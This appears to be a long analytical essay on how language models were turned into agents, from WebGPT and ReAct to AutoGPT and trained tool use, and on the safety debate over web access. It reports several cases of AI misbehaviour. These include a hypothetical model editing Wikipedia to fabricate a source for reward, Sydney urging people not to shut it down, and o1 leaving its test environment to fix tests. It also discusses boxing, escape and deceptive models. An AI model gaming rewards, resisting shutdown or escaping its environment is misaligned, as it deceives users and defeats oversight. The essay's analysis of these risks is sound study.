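Research groups at OpenAI, Google and Meta turned predictors into agents within two and a half years of GPT-3's release, as did individual programmers such as Shameem and Friedman.

Developers had different reasons for building these systems. Adept hoped to sell software that did people's work for them, which fits Gwern's economic argument. Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT to get more accurate answers, which is closer to Gwern's other argument, that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose its own data.

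Speed also gave people a reason to leave decisions to the software. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern points out that if a human overseer accounts for half of the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. WebShop's agents took less than 8 seconds per purchase on Amazon, so if a person spent 80 seconds checking each one, the process would take at least 11 times as long. But those agents bought the wrong thing about three times in four, so few owners would have wanted to remove the person until the agents became more competent.

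### What each conversion cost

The amount of work varied enormously. The table leaves out the cost of training the underlying language model for prediction.

| System | What the builders added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | A text browser, about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, or some 5,150 hours of human work | Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time |
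| LaMDA | Three tools and about 40,000 turns of dialogue showing their use | Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world |
| SayCan | 80,000 recorded robot episodes, affordances and a prompt with 17 examples | 74% of instructions completed in the mock kitchen |
| ReAct | A wrapper and one to six exemplars per prompt | 57% of household games won on average; 40% of purchases correct |
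| natbot | Less than seven kilobytes of code, including three examples | No published success rate |
| Cicero | A planner, a value network, message filters and records of up to 125,261 human games | Top 10% of league players with more than one game |

ReAct turned PaLM into an agent with little work because the environments already used text and accepted only a few commands, and because PaLM was so large. Smaller versions of PaLM answered HotpotQA questions worse with ReAct than when asked directly.

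WebShop allows a fairer comparison, because researchers tried two ways of turning a language model into an agent on the same task. ReAct prompted PaLM with one worked example and got better results than Yao, Chen and colleagues, who had used recorded sessions and reinforcement learning to train their models. But much of the work behind ReAct's result had already been done in training PaLM.

Someone who converts an existing model doesn't have to repeat that training. Friedman could write natbot in a few kilobytes because OpenAI already offered access to GPT-3. The extra work of conversion therefore matters more for predicting what people will do with language models than the total work, including training.

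Some prompted models had also received substantial training beyond prediction. InstructGPT, which planned the tabletop moves in Inner Monologue, had needed about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). That is nearly four times the hours people spent on WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons. The feedback taught the model to follow instructions in general, so later users could benefit without repeating the work.

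The commenter's claim that robots could use language models "without any training whatsoever" is true only of the language models. In SayCan, PaLM needed only a prompt, but the robot had to learn its skills before it could carry out the ones PaLM selected.

Turning a large language model into an agent takes little work when the environment is made of text, but not when the agent is a robot. Cicero doesn't show that the conversion is easy either, because Meta built most of that agent by other methods.

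### Cheap conversions and competent agents

A language model could be turned into an agent in an afternoon, but the resulting agent was unreliable. ReAct failed most of its shopping tasks in WebShop, and Verma and colleagues found that its success in household games depended on prompt examples that closely matched the task.

The systems that took more work to build generally performed better, but their tasks differed too much for the table to prove that the extra work was the reason. For example, a 56% preference for WebGPT's answers can't be compared directly with a 57% win rate in a text game.

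SayCan suggests why weak early results were a poor guide to later ones. Replacing FLAN with PaLM improved its results without any change to the robot's skills. A wrapper that works badly with one model may work much better with the next, without further work by its builder. *AGI isn't just a technology* makes a similar point about AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. AutoGPT's failure on a "first quick public try" was not a good reason to expect such agents to keep failing for long.

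### Where the agency lies

Unlike the forum commenter, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu of OpenAI wrote in August 2022, eight months after WebGPT, that language models "aren't independent agents" out of the box and so don't pursue their own goals in the world. They gave this as a reason such models might safely help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems follow human intentions. They added that the models don't need unrestricted internet access for this work.

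In the same passage, they proposed future versions of WebGPT as a possible foundation for these research assistants. Their statement is therefore compatible with predictors being easy to turn into agents. It describes a language model before anyone adds a wrapper, and OpenAI had already added one.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), MIT researcher Jacob Andreas argued that a language model can model the agents who wrote its training text without being an agent itself. Inferring what an author believes and wants helps the model predict how a document will continue.

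He demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who had written them. An ideal predictor would calculate

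p(next | text so far) = Σ p(author type | text so far) × p(next | author type)

where the sum runs over the three types of author. Suppose that A and B are the same size and don't overlap, and that an article begins with five statements from A. An author who believes everything would write such an opening only one time in 32, so the chance that the author believes only A is 32/33, or about 97%.

Andreas's network kept track of the author. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for A articles, the network wrote A-type text 89% of the time. But it had no consistent beliefs from one article to the next. Andreas concluded that the network as a whole was clearly not an agent with intentions of its own, though it could act like a particular author when given the right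 internal state.

A prompt can put a real model into such a state. Andreas cites tests in which researchers changed the text before TruthfulQA questions. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share of true answers rose from about 38% to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the share fell below 20%. The examples in ReAct's prompts may work similarly, by making the most probable continuation what someone solving a task step by step would write.

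This account supports part of the forum commenter's argument by explaining how prediction could teach a model to imitate goal-directed behaviour. But it's an exaggeration to say that all the training text came from agents. Andreas notes that some text comes from automated processes or has no particular communicative purpose. Even purposeful authors rarely write down browser commands, so Nakano and colleagues had to collect demonstrations.

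Andreas also noted that the language models of 2022 could not form new long-term memories, solve planning problems well, or reason about continuous perception and control, all of which robust decision-making requires. The builders of these systems often supplied what was missing. WebGPT's wrapper saved quotations, Cicero's planner searched for moves, and SayCan's controllers handled the robot's movements.

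LaMDA also relied on the wrapper around its network for memory. In a discussion called *LaMDA is not an LLM*, a participant citing Google's paper said that LaMDA had no iterative process in its network and no medium-term memory, but did have outside tools. For LaMDA to use an earlier search result, the wrapper had to put it back into the text.

The wrapper also keeps the goal fixed. A language model can continue one prompt as a helpful shopper and the next as a conspiracy theorist. In an action loop, the wrapper repeats the same task at each step, and the model chooses a command that fits it. In SayCan, the choice also depends on the affordances. The agency therefore belongs to the whole system, although a better language model may improve its competence more than any other change.

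### Barak's intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly compared intelligence to physical strength in *GPT as an intelligence forklift* in May 2023. He is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. The strength then belongs to the combination of driver and machine. He offered this comparison as an alternative to the assumption that intelligence and independence always increase together, which people tend to make because humans gained both as they evolved.

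Barak thinks a GPT model can add intelligence to any agent that uses it, whether human or AI. It is a general problem-solver because so many problems can take the form of continuing a text. For example, someone could give a future model a year of physics papers and ask it to predict the next one.

In replies to readers, Barak accepted that people could turn a predictor into an agent by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and that tools alone wouldn't provide the same economic benefits as agents. He disagreed with Gwern about where an agent's intelligence comes from. A model can take trillions of training steps on existing text, but not if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation behind an agent built on GPT-4.

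OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT support the general point that a predictor can be adapted with little further computation. Fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computation that had gone into training GPT-3 to predict text.

But if agency is such a thin layer, adding it should be easy, so Barak's picture supports the claim that predictors are easily made into agents, which he might seem to oppose. One commenter on his post argued that training a model to predict mostly gives it intelligence rather than agency, but that the result "can very easily be turned into an agent" and competition encourages people to do so. The two sides largely agreed about what people could build.

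They disagreed about the consequences. Barak thought that if many agents drew most of their intelligence from the same predictor, a world of many competing agents was more likely than one dominated by a single AI, though he added that it might not be safer. The commenter doubted that the point about computation was as true or as interesting as Barak believed.

ReAct gives one reason for doubt. A smaller PaLM fine-tuned on a few thousand successful trajectories outperformed the largest PaLM given only a prompt. The predictor supplied nearly all of the computation in both cases, so a small part of the computation can make a large difference to performance.

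### What reinforcement learning added

In 2022, there was little evidence for Gwern's claim that agents learn better. Selecting the best of 64 answers improved WebGPT's results more than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning also failed to raise the success rate in WebShop. A later entry on Gwern's page *June 2021 News* (2021) describes ReAct as "beating RL agents". That was true in WebShop, but the system it beat in the household game had learned by imitating experts.

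The clearest exception was DeepMind's browser network, which needed reinforcement learning to match human performance, but it also needed demonstrations and wasn't a language model.

Such results are consistent with Gwern's essay. He calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Pretraining on text gives a model a better starting point. In 2024, OpenAI began releasing models, starting with o1, that were first trained as predictors and then learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

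These models weaken Barak's distinction between a predictor that supplies the intelligence and a thin layer that makes it useful. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning test, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to reason in this way, solved about ten times as many problems as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Neither model had tools, so GPT-5's advantage came from working out the answers rather than from acting on the world. The models may also have differed in their original training, and GPT-5 used more computation for each answer. Even so, reinforcement learning probably contributed more to GPT-5's problem-solving than Barak implied by calling the additional training an "adapter".

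Whether this proves Gwern right depends on what counts as an action. His essay counts choices within a computation as actions, such as how long to work on a problem and which parts of the input to focus on. A model that learns to spend longer on a hard problem is learning to act by that definition, but it's still a tool by Karnofsky's if it only displays the result.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool. An agent can always just answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it may do better when actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. It doesn't show which approach learns more from a given amount of computation, which was Barak's concern.

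Barak had also expected training by reward to become harder as tasks got longer. In other forum comments, posting as boazbarak, he predicted that an AI working independently for long periods would consist of parts that each made short-term progress people could understand. A self-driving car, for example, would cross the United States by completing many small stretches, not by training on a reward that came only when it reached Los Angeles. If reinforcement learning worked on long tasks without such intermediate goals, that would count against his prediction.

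Training may also make language models more like agents before anyone gives them a wrapper. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include o1 getting out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 already had a task and could run commands, so the incident is better evidence of persistence than of a goal that arose by itself.

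### Grading the prediction of 2012

In April 2023, Ben West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether people could now judge Karnofsky's prediction that advanced AI would be a tool by default. His post, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, compared this prediction with the views of Yudkowsky and Gwern. West was partly responding to people who dismissed Yudkowsky because of his past predictions. He also wanted to know whether plans for AI safety could rely on AI remaining more like a tool.

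JP Addison thought both sides of the debate over tool AI had been "fairly wrong". AI had become much more general than supporters of tool AI would have expected, yet it was "extremely non-agentic". He viewed Karnofsky's position more favourably after rereading him, because Karnofsky seemed to have argued mainly that AI need not be an agent, and the AI of 2023 fitted that view. Addison still expected agents to arrive later.

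A commenter named Habryka objected that the models predicted humans, who are agents. He mentioned Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to persuade people not to shut it down. Addison replied that an AI that could pass the entrance exam for American law schools should have shown more initiative. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, had needed to "coax and prod" GPT-4 through its tests of independent action.

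The two judgments could differ because they were about different abilities. Sydney's messages showed that a model could write what a determined agent would write, while the GPT-4 tests measured whether it could carry out a series of useful steps. A model might do well at one and badly at the other, as Andreas's account suggests.

Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought it was already clear that AI was heading toward agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. He said he would be proved wrong if the best systems five years later, in April 2028, were still "basically autocomplete", unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn during use. This would count only if coordination to slow the development of agents was not the reason.

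Most of the other predictions were harder to test. In the discussion under *AGI isn't just a technology*, one defender of Gwern's view said it implied only that people would add agency to other improvements in AI, and that the advantage of doing so might be huge or "so tiny it's essentially not used". This prediction is hard to refute because it allows for both outcomes. Systems like natbot, which acted but had no measured success, would confirm it as easily as a reliable agent would.

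A copy of *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* on another forum drew a different objection from one commenter, who argued that older warnings had exaggerated how hard it would be to give an AI a sensible goal. In one well-known story, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the room, because more water makes it more certain that the cauldron is full. The commenter expected that a robot with a language model would simply fill the cauldron, and another reader suggested SayCan as an early example.

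SayCan interpreted ordinary requests sensibly, but it could choose only from a list of tested skills, none of which could cause serious damage such as flooding a room. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how a more capable agent would behave with fewer restrictions.

In a comment on West's original post, RobertM rejected the distinction between tools and agents as a guide to safety. He argued that if an AI could make better plans than people for changing the world, it would hardly matter whether its developers also let it carry them out. People would use the plans, and people online had already shown how quickly they would connect the AI to other software themselves. This argument applies to a planner far more capable than any system of 2022. WebGPT could not have made such plans, so the harm it could do depended largely on what its browser let it do.

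## Was it dangerous to connect a language model to the web?

WebGPT's browser let the model reach beyond OpenAI's own computers in two ways, by sending a search query to Bing or by opening a link that already existed on a page. The model had this access to the live web both during training and when answering questions. Nakano and colleagues judged that there was very little risk of the model exploiting real-world side effects of its actions, partly because the browser allowed so little and partly because the model was weak.

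The WebGPT paper warns that a model with a less restricted browser could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human had demonstrated this, the model might stumble on it during reinforcement learning. The reward model might then score the well-referenced answer highly, and training would make the behavior more likely. WebGPT couldn't do this because it had no command for filling in forms.

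The researchers accepted that a capable enough system could get around such limits, citing a science-fiction novel, but they thought WebGPT was far below that level. As models became more capable, they wanted developers to make a stronger case for safety before giving a model web access, even just for training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave and alert its developers if it does. They did not say how capable a model would have to be to require a stronger case, or what that case should contain.

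### Can opening a link do harm?

After OpenAI announced WebGPT, someone on an AI safety forum asked whether the company had just let GPT-3 "out of the box". Boxing an AI means keeping it in a closed environment with few ways to affect anything outside. One person replied that the question hardly applied because GPT-3 was not an artificial general intelligence. Another questioned the assumption that following links is harmless.

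A browser sends a GET request to ask a website for a page, and POST, PUT and DELETE requests to send, change or remove data. By convention, a GET request shouldn't change anything that matters. A program that only opens links would be safe if every website followed this convention, but many don't. Browsers used to load links in advance to save time, and they became more cautious partly because this had logged people out, deleted files and banned users from sites.

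The limits on WebGPT's browser made harm unlikely but not impossible. Opening some links can delete files or ban people, but such links usually work only for someone who has logged in, and WebGPT couldn't log in because it couldn't type into forms. A few links, such as those that cancel a subscription, may work for anyone who opens them. Search queries also sent information out, since Bing received whatever text the model wrote in them.

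The risk also depends on whether the model merely causes a side effect or exploits one. If WebGPT had cancelled a stranger's subscription by opening a link, it would have received no reward for the cancellation, so training would not have reinforced the action. Exploitation requires a side effect that raises the model's score, as an invented Wikipedia source might. The paper's risk assessment concentrates on exploitation, but accidents can happen without any reward.

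### "Reinforcement learning on the internet"

A longer dispute took place in August 2022 in the comments on a forum post by Jacob Hilton about common misconceptions of OpenAI. Hilton, who had led the WebGPT project, wrote that he had worked on it to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI whose work is hard to check). Another commenter asked why Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought building WebGPT was bad if the aim was truthful AI.

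Habryka answered that WebGPT was roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet", and that this was about the worst direction AI could take in terms of immediate risk. He objected to training an AI where agency earns a high reward and many actions have permanent side effects. He added later that such effects also make the training very hard to supervise. He didn't think it was risky to connect GPT-3 to the web at its level of ability at the time, or that "letting the AI out of the box" was the best description of the problem.

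Habryka's phrase wrongly describes the WebGPT model that OpenAI put forward, which used only behaviour cloning and rejection sampling. But the researchers had also trained versions with reinforcement learning on the live web, in sessions limited to between 20 and 100 actions. They left these versions out because the gains were small, not because they considered them dangerous. The phrase therefore fits an experiment that OpenAI ran, and it might have fitted the main model too if the results had been better.

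Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, also pointed out that WebGPT's reward came from human judgements of its answers and browsing, not from long-term consequences on the internet that nobody could follow. A model trained this way has no incentive to change a website unless the change makes its answer look better. Habryka worried that training a model on human approval, with so many possible actions, would itself tend to make it more strategic and deceptive. The Wikipedia example in OpenAI's paper describes a simple version of this, so both sides agreed it could happen in principle.

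Choosing the best of many attempts avoids this training pressure, but it increases contact with the web. With 64 attempts of up to 100 actions each, the largest WebGPT model could take as many as 6,400 actions to answer one question. The reward model discards 63 of the attempts after all of them have been made. This is harmless as long as the attempts only read pages, and WebGPT's browser allowed little else. If the attempts could place orders or send messages, even the discarded ones would have real effects.

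### Does keeping a model off the web make it safer?

Hilton had argued before this exchange, in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, that the more capable a model is, the less access to the outside world it needs to cause harm. Restrictions would therefore have to be severe to improve safety much, and would then greatly hinder research. He favoured assessing the risks conservatively before each experiment and monitoring the model. In the short term, though, he saw an advantage in this kind of research revealing risks while the stakes are low and giving organisations practice in dealing with them.

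In August, Habryka quoted this passage and drew the opposite conclusion from its first premise. He argued that if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, developers should restrict access heavily and accept the drawbacks. He is right that a precaution can be necessary despite its drawbacks. He also thought milder restrictions would help, by making it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works and how to manipulate people. This second argument is less convincing for language models, which have already learned a good deal about both from their training text.

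Hilton had considered one further argument for boxing. There may be a period when AI can do serious damage but can't yet escape from a closed environment, and a habit of giving models web access would be most harmful then. He did not find this persuasive, but he did say that developers should think carefully before training models for tasks that require real-world side effects. WebGPT's task didn't require them, because it could answer a question just by reading. Adept's ACT-1 was meant for tasks that did, and in one of its videos it wrote to a seller on Craigslist.

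Habryka thought most plans for AI alignment already assumed the period Hilton described. He believed the leading companies intended to confine AIs they did not fully trust and use them for alignment research, citing OpenAI's statement that language models would not need unrestricted internet access for such work. Another commenter could hardly think of anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive confinement, and thought the statement was about keeping the model offline during training so that it would turn out well. If Habryka was right about the plans, WebGPT weakened a safeguard that OpenAI would later need. But the statement is too short to show which reading is correct.

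Christiano thought the safeguard was worth little in any case. He preferred less intelligent models that do more useful work to smarter models that achieve impressive results with fewer resources. A company that wants answers of a certain quality might give a modest model a browser, or train a much more capable model that doesn't need one. Christiano considered the first option safer because he believed that most of the danger comes from making models smarter. He thought smarter models were more likely to optimise in ways that people don't understand, or to behave well only until they have an opportunity to do otherwise.

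He added that an AI smart enough to be dangerous with web access would probably be dangerous without it. To be useful, it would need better opportunities than a browser provides, including access to the company's internal systems and a role in improving its AI. A company that relied on isolation would be in an unstable position, where a single leak could be catastrophic. In his comparison, developers should build an AI that wouldn't stab them in the back if it had a knife, and requiring all knives to be plastic would do little to help.

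WebGPT's results give some support to the idea that web access can replace intelligence. On TruthfulQA, even the 760-million-parameter WebGPT model gave true answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 230 times as large. The browser doesn't explain the whole difference, since WebGPT had also learned from human demonstrations and feedback, and larger GPT-3 models were not more truthful and informative than smaller ones on this test.

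The weak point in Christiano's argument is the assumption that a company will choose between a more capable model and web access. OpenAI gave the browser to its 175-billion-parameter model as well. If a company trains the most capable model it can and then connects it to the web, web access adds to the risk instead of replacing part of it. One commenter also objected that intelligence is not a single quantity. Boxing could produce a model that knows a lot about its task but very little about the people and systems around it, which might be safer than a model that is moderately good at everything.

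Nakano and colleagues thank Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project. Christiano had also told the team that he thought the case for significant risk was very weak. He mentioned these conversations to show that he hadn't made up his argument afterwards.

When an AI company's agent does something unauthorised on an outside system, how it got access affects which arguments the incident supports. If the agent used a connection that its developers had left open, tighter restrictions would have prevented the harm, as Habryka would expect. If it broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed, the incident supports both Christiano's warning about relying on isolation and Habryka's concern about what training rewards. Hilton's argument depends on developers learning from low-stakes failures before they build something more capable.

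### Precedent and faster progress

Neither Habryka nor Christiano expected WebGPT itself to cause a disaster. Christiano put its share of the risk from OpenAI's activities below 0.1%. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, since by his estimate the project took up 4–5% of the company's research staff. They differed partly because Christiano was counting only direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing AI to the public. He said that if he included indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, he would probably move his estimate back towards the project's share of the company's work.

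Habryka was mostly concerned about indirect effects. He expected WebGPT's main effect to be that more people would work in the same direction, and he thought Adept was already doing something similar. He accepted the case for finding risky behaviour early, but only with strong safeguards and a clear message that this kind of research should soon stop. The message in OpenAI's paper was weaker because it called for a rising burden of proof but not for anyone to stop.

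Christiano thought that a norm against web access might do more harm than good. He thought it would mainly change how strong an AI had to be before people considered it dangerous. He also expected that if a successor to WebGPT found ways to score well without doing what people wanted, researchers would learn a lot from the example, with almost no direct harm.

WebGPT had already provided one such lesson, that references can convince raters without being representative, and Hilton's post mentions signs that simple human judgement was failing as a training objective. But the researchers could probably have learned this from a stored copy of the web, since the problem is how people judge quotations. The lesson is therefore a better reason for running the experiment than for connecting the model to the live web.

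WebGPT was also less of a first step than the dispute might suggest. One commenter pointed out that Facebook's dialogue model with search had come first, which would be some evidence that OpenAI was following others. A reply noted that Facebook's model had much less control over what it read. The WebGPT paper cites work from 2017 and 2018 that used behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning to control web browsers, to which WebGPT added a large language model and the live web.

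There was the least evidence on whether WebGPT had sped up AI progress in general. Habryka had the impression that the average OpenAI researcher was about ten times as efficient at bringing advanced AI closer as the average DeepMind researcher, but he offered no calculation. He also thought WebGPT was among OpenAI's worst projects in this respect because it could make AI much more profitable. Christiano attributed almost all of the acceleration to larger models and to products that bring in money and attention. He conceded that the best argument against WebGPT was that it was a "cool thing to do with AI" and might attract more people to the area. He could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, but he didn't believe that it had.

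WebGPT's effect depends on how soon someone else would have built a similar system. Google's LaMDA, which could also send repeated queries to a search system, appeared a month after WebGPT. If OpenAI had not built WebGPT, language models that search the web would probably have arrived at about the same time, though they might not have been able to browse from page to page.

### The limits on ReAct

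Two months after this exchange, Yao and colleagues included a short ethics statement in the ReAct paper, warning that connecting a large language model to the web or to physical surroundings could be dangerous because the model might look up private or inappropriate information or take harmful actions. The concern about private information went beyond OpenAI's risk assessment, which had concentrated on what a model might change, because a model can violate someone's privacy just by reading.

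ReAct reduced these risks by limiting which websites the model could use and what it could do there. The researchers considered Wikipedia and WebShop free of private information. The model couldn't edit Wikipedia, so the trick in OpenAI's example was impossible here too, and its WebShop purchases weren't real. Habryka's objection to training on the live web doesn't apply to the main experiments either, because PaLM's weights stayed fixed.

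These limits were specific to the experiments. ReAct works with whatever commands the wrapper accepts, so someone could replace the three Wikipedia commands with ones that send email and still be using ReAct. The researchers published their prompts and code for running it on GPT-3. In their ethics statement, they ask other researchers to be aware of the risks before designing more extensive experiments. In the paper's conclusion, they suggest that combining ReAct with reinforcement learning could produce stronger agents.

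## What became of these methods after ChatGPT?

Most agents built on language models still run the action loop of 2022, but the share of the work done outside the model has changed. In the spring of 2023, programmers built larger wrappers around unchanged models. Later, developers trained models to do much of what wrappers and prompts had done.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards began AutoGPT when OpenAI published GPT-4 in March 2023. According to AutoGPT's documentation, the idea was to "let an LLM decide what to do over and over" and put the results back into the prompt. ReAct had already done this for single questions, games and purchases, but AutoGPT was meant for broad, open-ended goals.

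Weng (2023) reproduces AutoGPT's prompt, in which the user supplies a name, a role and a few goals. Its 20 commands include searching Google, running Python code, sending a tweet and starting another GPT agent. At each step, the model must write a thought, its reasoning, a plan that sets its own subgoals, a criticism of itself and a summary for the user, followed by one command. The prompt also includes an instruction never to seek the user's help, although the user had to authorise every action.

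A ReAct agent keeps the whole record of its steps in the prompt, which is impractical for a long task. According to LangChain's comparison of the new projects, AutoGPT instead stored its steps in a database and retrieved those closest in meaning to the current situation.

BabyAGI came from Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm, who wanted to automate a whole company with GPT-4, Fortune (2023) reported. His program, about 100 lines long, kept a list of tasks and used the model in three ways:

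```
tasks = [first_task]
repeat:
    task   = remove first item from tasks
    result = language_model(do task, objective, related results)
    store result
    tasks  = tasks + language_model(suggest new tasks, result)
    tasks  = language_model(put tasks in order, objective)
```

LangChain had what it called anecdotal evidence that ordinary agents sometimes forgot their objective after a few steps, and it thought an explicit list might help.

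In spring 2023, *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) grouped AutoGPT and BabyAGI with ReAct, PAL and others as agents that decide their own goals. This overstated PAL's autonomy, since PAL wrote one program for one problem. Even AutoGPT and BabyAGI chose only the subgoals, because the user supplied the objective.

BabyAGI's basic weakness was that the "result" of a task could be only text. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to running the program, warns that without tools it lists tasks but gets no concrete results from carrying them out. Later tasks then build on whatever the model wrote. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* reported that some users had got working code out of it, but only with a lot of guidance. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* described agents that repeated one task in a loop or got stuck after inventing a step, and attributed both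 problems to the lack of external feedback.

Weng added that models had trouble changing a plan after an unexpected error. AutoGPT's self-criticism was not a reliable fix, because it came from the same model that had made the plan.

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) ran several models in the same kind of wrapper to test how much the choice of model mattered. In WebShop and ALFWorld, GPT-4 did better than systems trained by imitation, while GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude did worse than those systems. The open model Vicuna completed no tasks in either, in WebShop because it couldn't write commands in the required format. The models needed one to three examples of how to use the tools, not just descriptions of them. *AutoGen* (2023), which presents a rival framework, also reports difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow the rules of the MiniWoB++ browser tasks.

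The additions did not last long in their original form. AutoGPT had removed its external memory databases by 5 June 2023, and *Giving Auto-GPT Long-Term Memory with Weaviate* (Shorten and Hwang, 2023) described the removal as temporary. AutoGPT's documentation later explained that changes to the memory system had made four of the databases incompatible. The AutoGPT project now calls the original program an experiment that has finished its first research phase. BabyAGI's original code is in an archive, according to a copy of that project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. In AutoGPT's successor product, the user designs each agent as a workflow, so a person again chooses the steps.

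### From Toolformer to trained tool use

Meta's *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, February 2023) kept the wrapper simple and trained the model itself to use tools. It used ordinary text to teach GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, when to call a calculator, a calendar, a translator, Wikipedia search or a question-answering system.

First, they showed GPT-J a few examples and had it insert possible tool calls into a large collection of web text. A program ran every call, then measured whether the result made the following words easier to predict:

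gain = min(L_no call, L_call without result) − L_call with result

Each L is a loss, the weighted average of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to the next five tokens of the text, with the nearest weighted most heavily. The program kept calls whose gain exceeded a threshold, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with these calls included.

In a sentence about the length of the Nile, a call placed just before the figure "6,853 km" returned that same figure and had a gain of 2.08, meaning that it made the next few tokens about eight times as probable on average (e^2.08 ≈ 8). In another sentence, the model inserted the meaningless question "Who was last time I was with?", and the program discarded the call because its gain was −1.23.

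To train a model on its own tool calls, TALM had needed questions with known answers, while Toolformer needed only text and a handful of examples. It kept the calls whose results helped the model predict the text that followed. But it judged each call separately. To find out which team a footballer plays for now, a model might need to check the date and then use it in a search. The date alone barely helps to predict the team's name, so the method would probably discard the first step. Schick and colleagues acknowledged that Toolformer could not chain tools or refine a search as WebGPT did. The method was also inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

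OpenAI brought tool calls to ChatGPT in March 2023 with plugins, outside services that the model could use after reading a description of them. In June it introduced function calling. A developer lists the available functions and the inputs each one takes, and the model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for this, replies with a function's name and its inputs as structured data. This replaced the tedious work of parsing the model's output, which, as Weng noted, a lot of AutoGPT's code had dealt with. AutoGPT's *Releases* describes version 0.4.3 as preparation for function calling.

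Reinforcement learning then let developers reward a whole series of tool calls. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it had used this method to teach its o3 and o4-mini models how and when to use tools. The models could reason, call a tool, read the result and continue reasoning before answering.

OpenAI did not publish the reward it used, but an academic paper of the same year, *Search-R1* by Bowen Jin and colleagues, shows a simple version. A model answers questions from datasets including HotpotQA by alternating between reasoning and searching. The reward R is 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form, training applies the WebShop agents' rule to every token y_t that the model wrote, changing the weights in proportion to

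(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(y_t | everything before y_t)

Here b is the reward expected beforehand, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make a token more probable. The sum leaves out the search results because they come from the search engine. After a success, every thought and query in the trajectory becomes more probable, including a first query that was useful only because of the second.

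A reward like this doesn't measure the steps leading to the answer, so if the model reasons badly or searches pointlessly but still gets the answer right, training strengthens those steps too.

With such training, the prompt no longer has to show worked trajectories, and the wrapper doesn't need a rule for when to switch from searching to reasoning. The wrapper still has to run the tools and decide what to permit. Willison defines tool use as a model's request for an outside program to run something and return the result, which is still the action loop. One of his tools, a database agent, requires the user's approval before making a change, though a setting turns this off.

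Training may also tie a model to one wrapper. In July 2026, Willison relayed a report by the programmer Armin Ronacher about Pi, a program for running coding agents. Newer Claude models sometimes added invented fields when they called Pi's file-editing tool, while older ones did not. Ronacher's theory is that Anthropic trained the newer models on the editing tool in its own product, Claude Code. If so, some of Claude Code's format is now in the models' weights, where other developers can't change it.

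Two of AutoGPT's ideas, delegation to sub-agents and retrieval of past work, have returned in trained models or as ordinary tools. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can create and direct up to 100 sub-agents without a predefined workflow. AutoGPT's prompt included a similar command, but its model had not been trained to divide up work. AutoGPT's wrapper also fetched old steps automatically, whereas Claude received two tools in 2025 that let it search past conversations itself.

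### From WebGPT to computer use

When OpenAI introduced a browsing plugin for ChatGPT in March 2023, it cited WebGPT as one of the inspirations and, as with WebGPT, kept the browser from submitting forms.

OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, searches the web and writes a cited report. OpenAI wrote that it had learned to plan a search, go back, and react to what it found through reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning was central to deep research, but it had added little to WebGPT, whose best version was trained differently. OpenAI warned that deep research might fail to distinguish authoritative information from rumours, a weakness WebGPT also had. Google's product of the same name, released in December 2024, first shows the user a research plan to approve or change.

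Products that operate ordinary software took a different approach from ACT-1. They adopted the interface that Humphreys and colleagues had favoured in 2022, with the screen as input and the mouse and keyboard as output. In October 2024, Anthropic explained that Claude looked at screenshots and counted the pixels to where it should click. Claude had trained on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and could then use others. Anthropic had kept it off the internet during this training for safety, the precaution Habryka had wanted. Because Claude saw separate screenshots, it could miss things that appeared only briefly, much as DeepMind's network had missed button presses.

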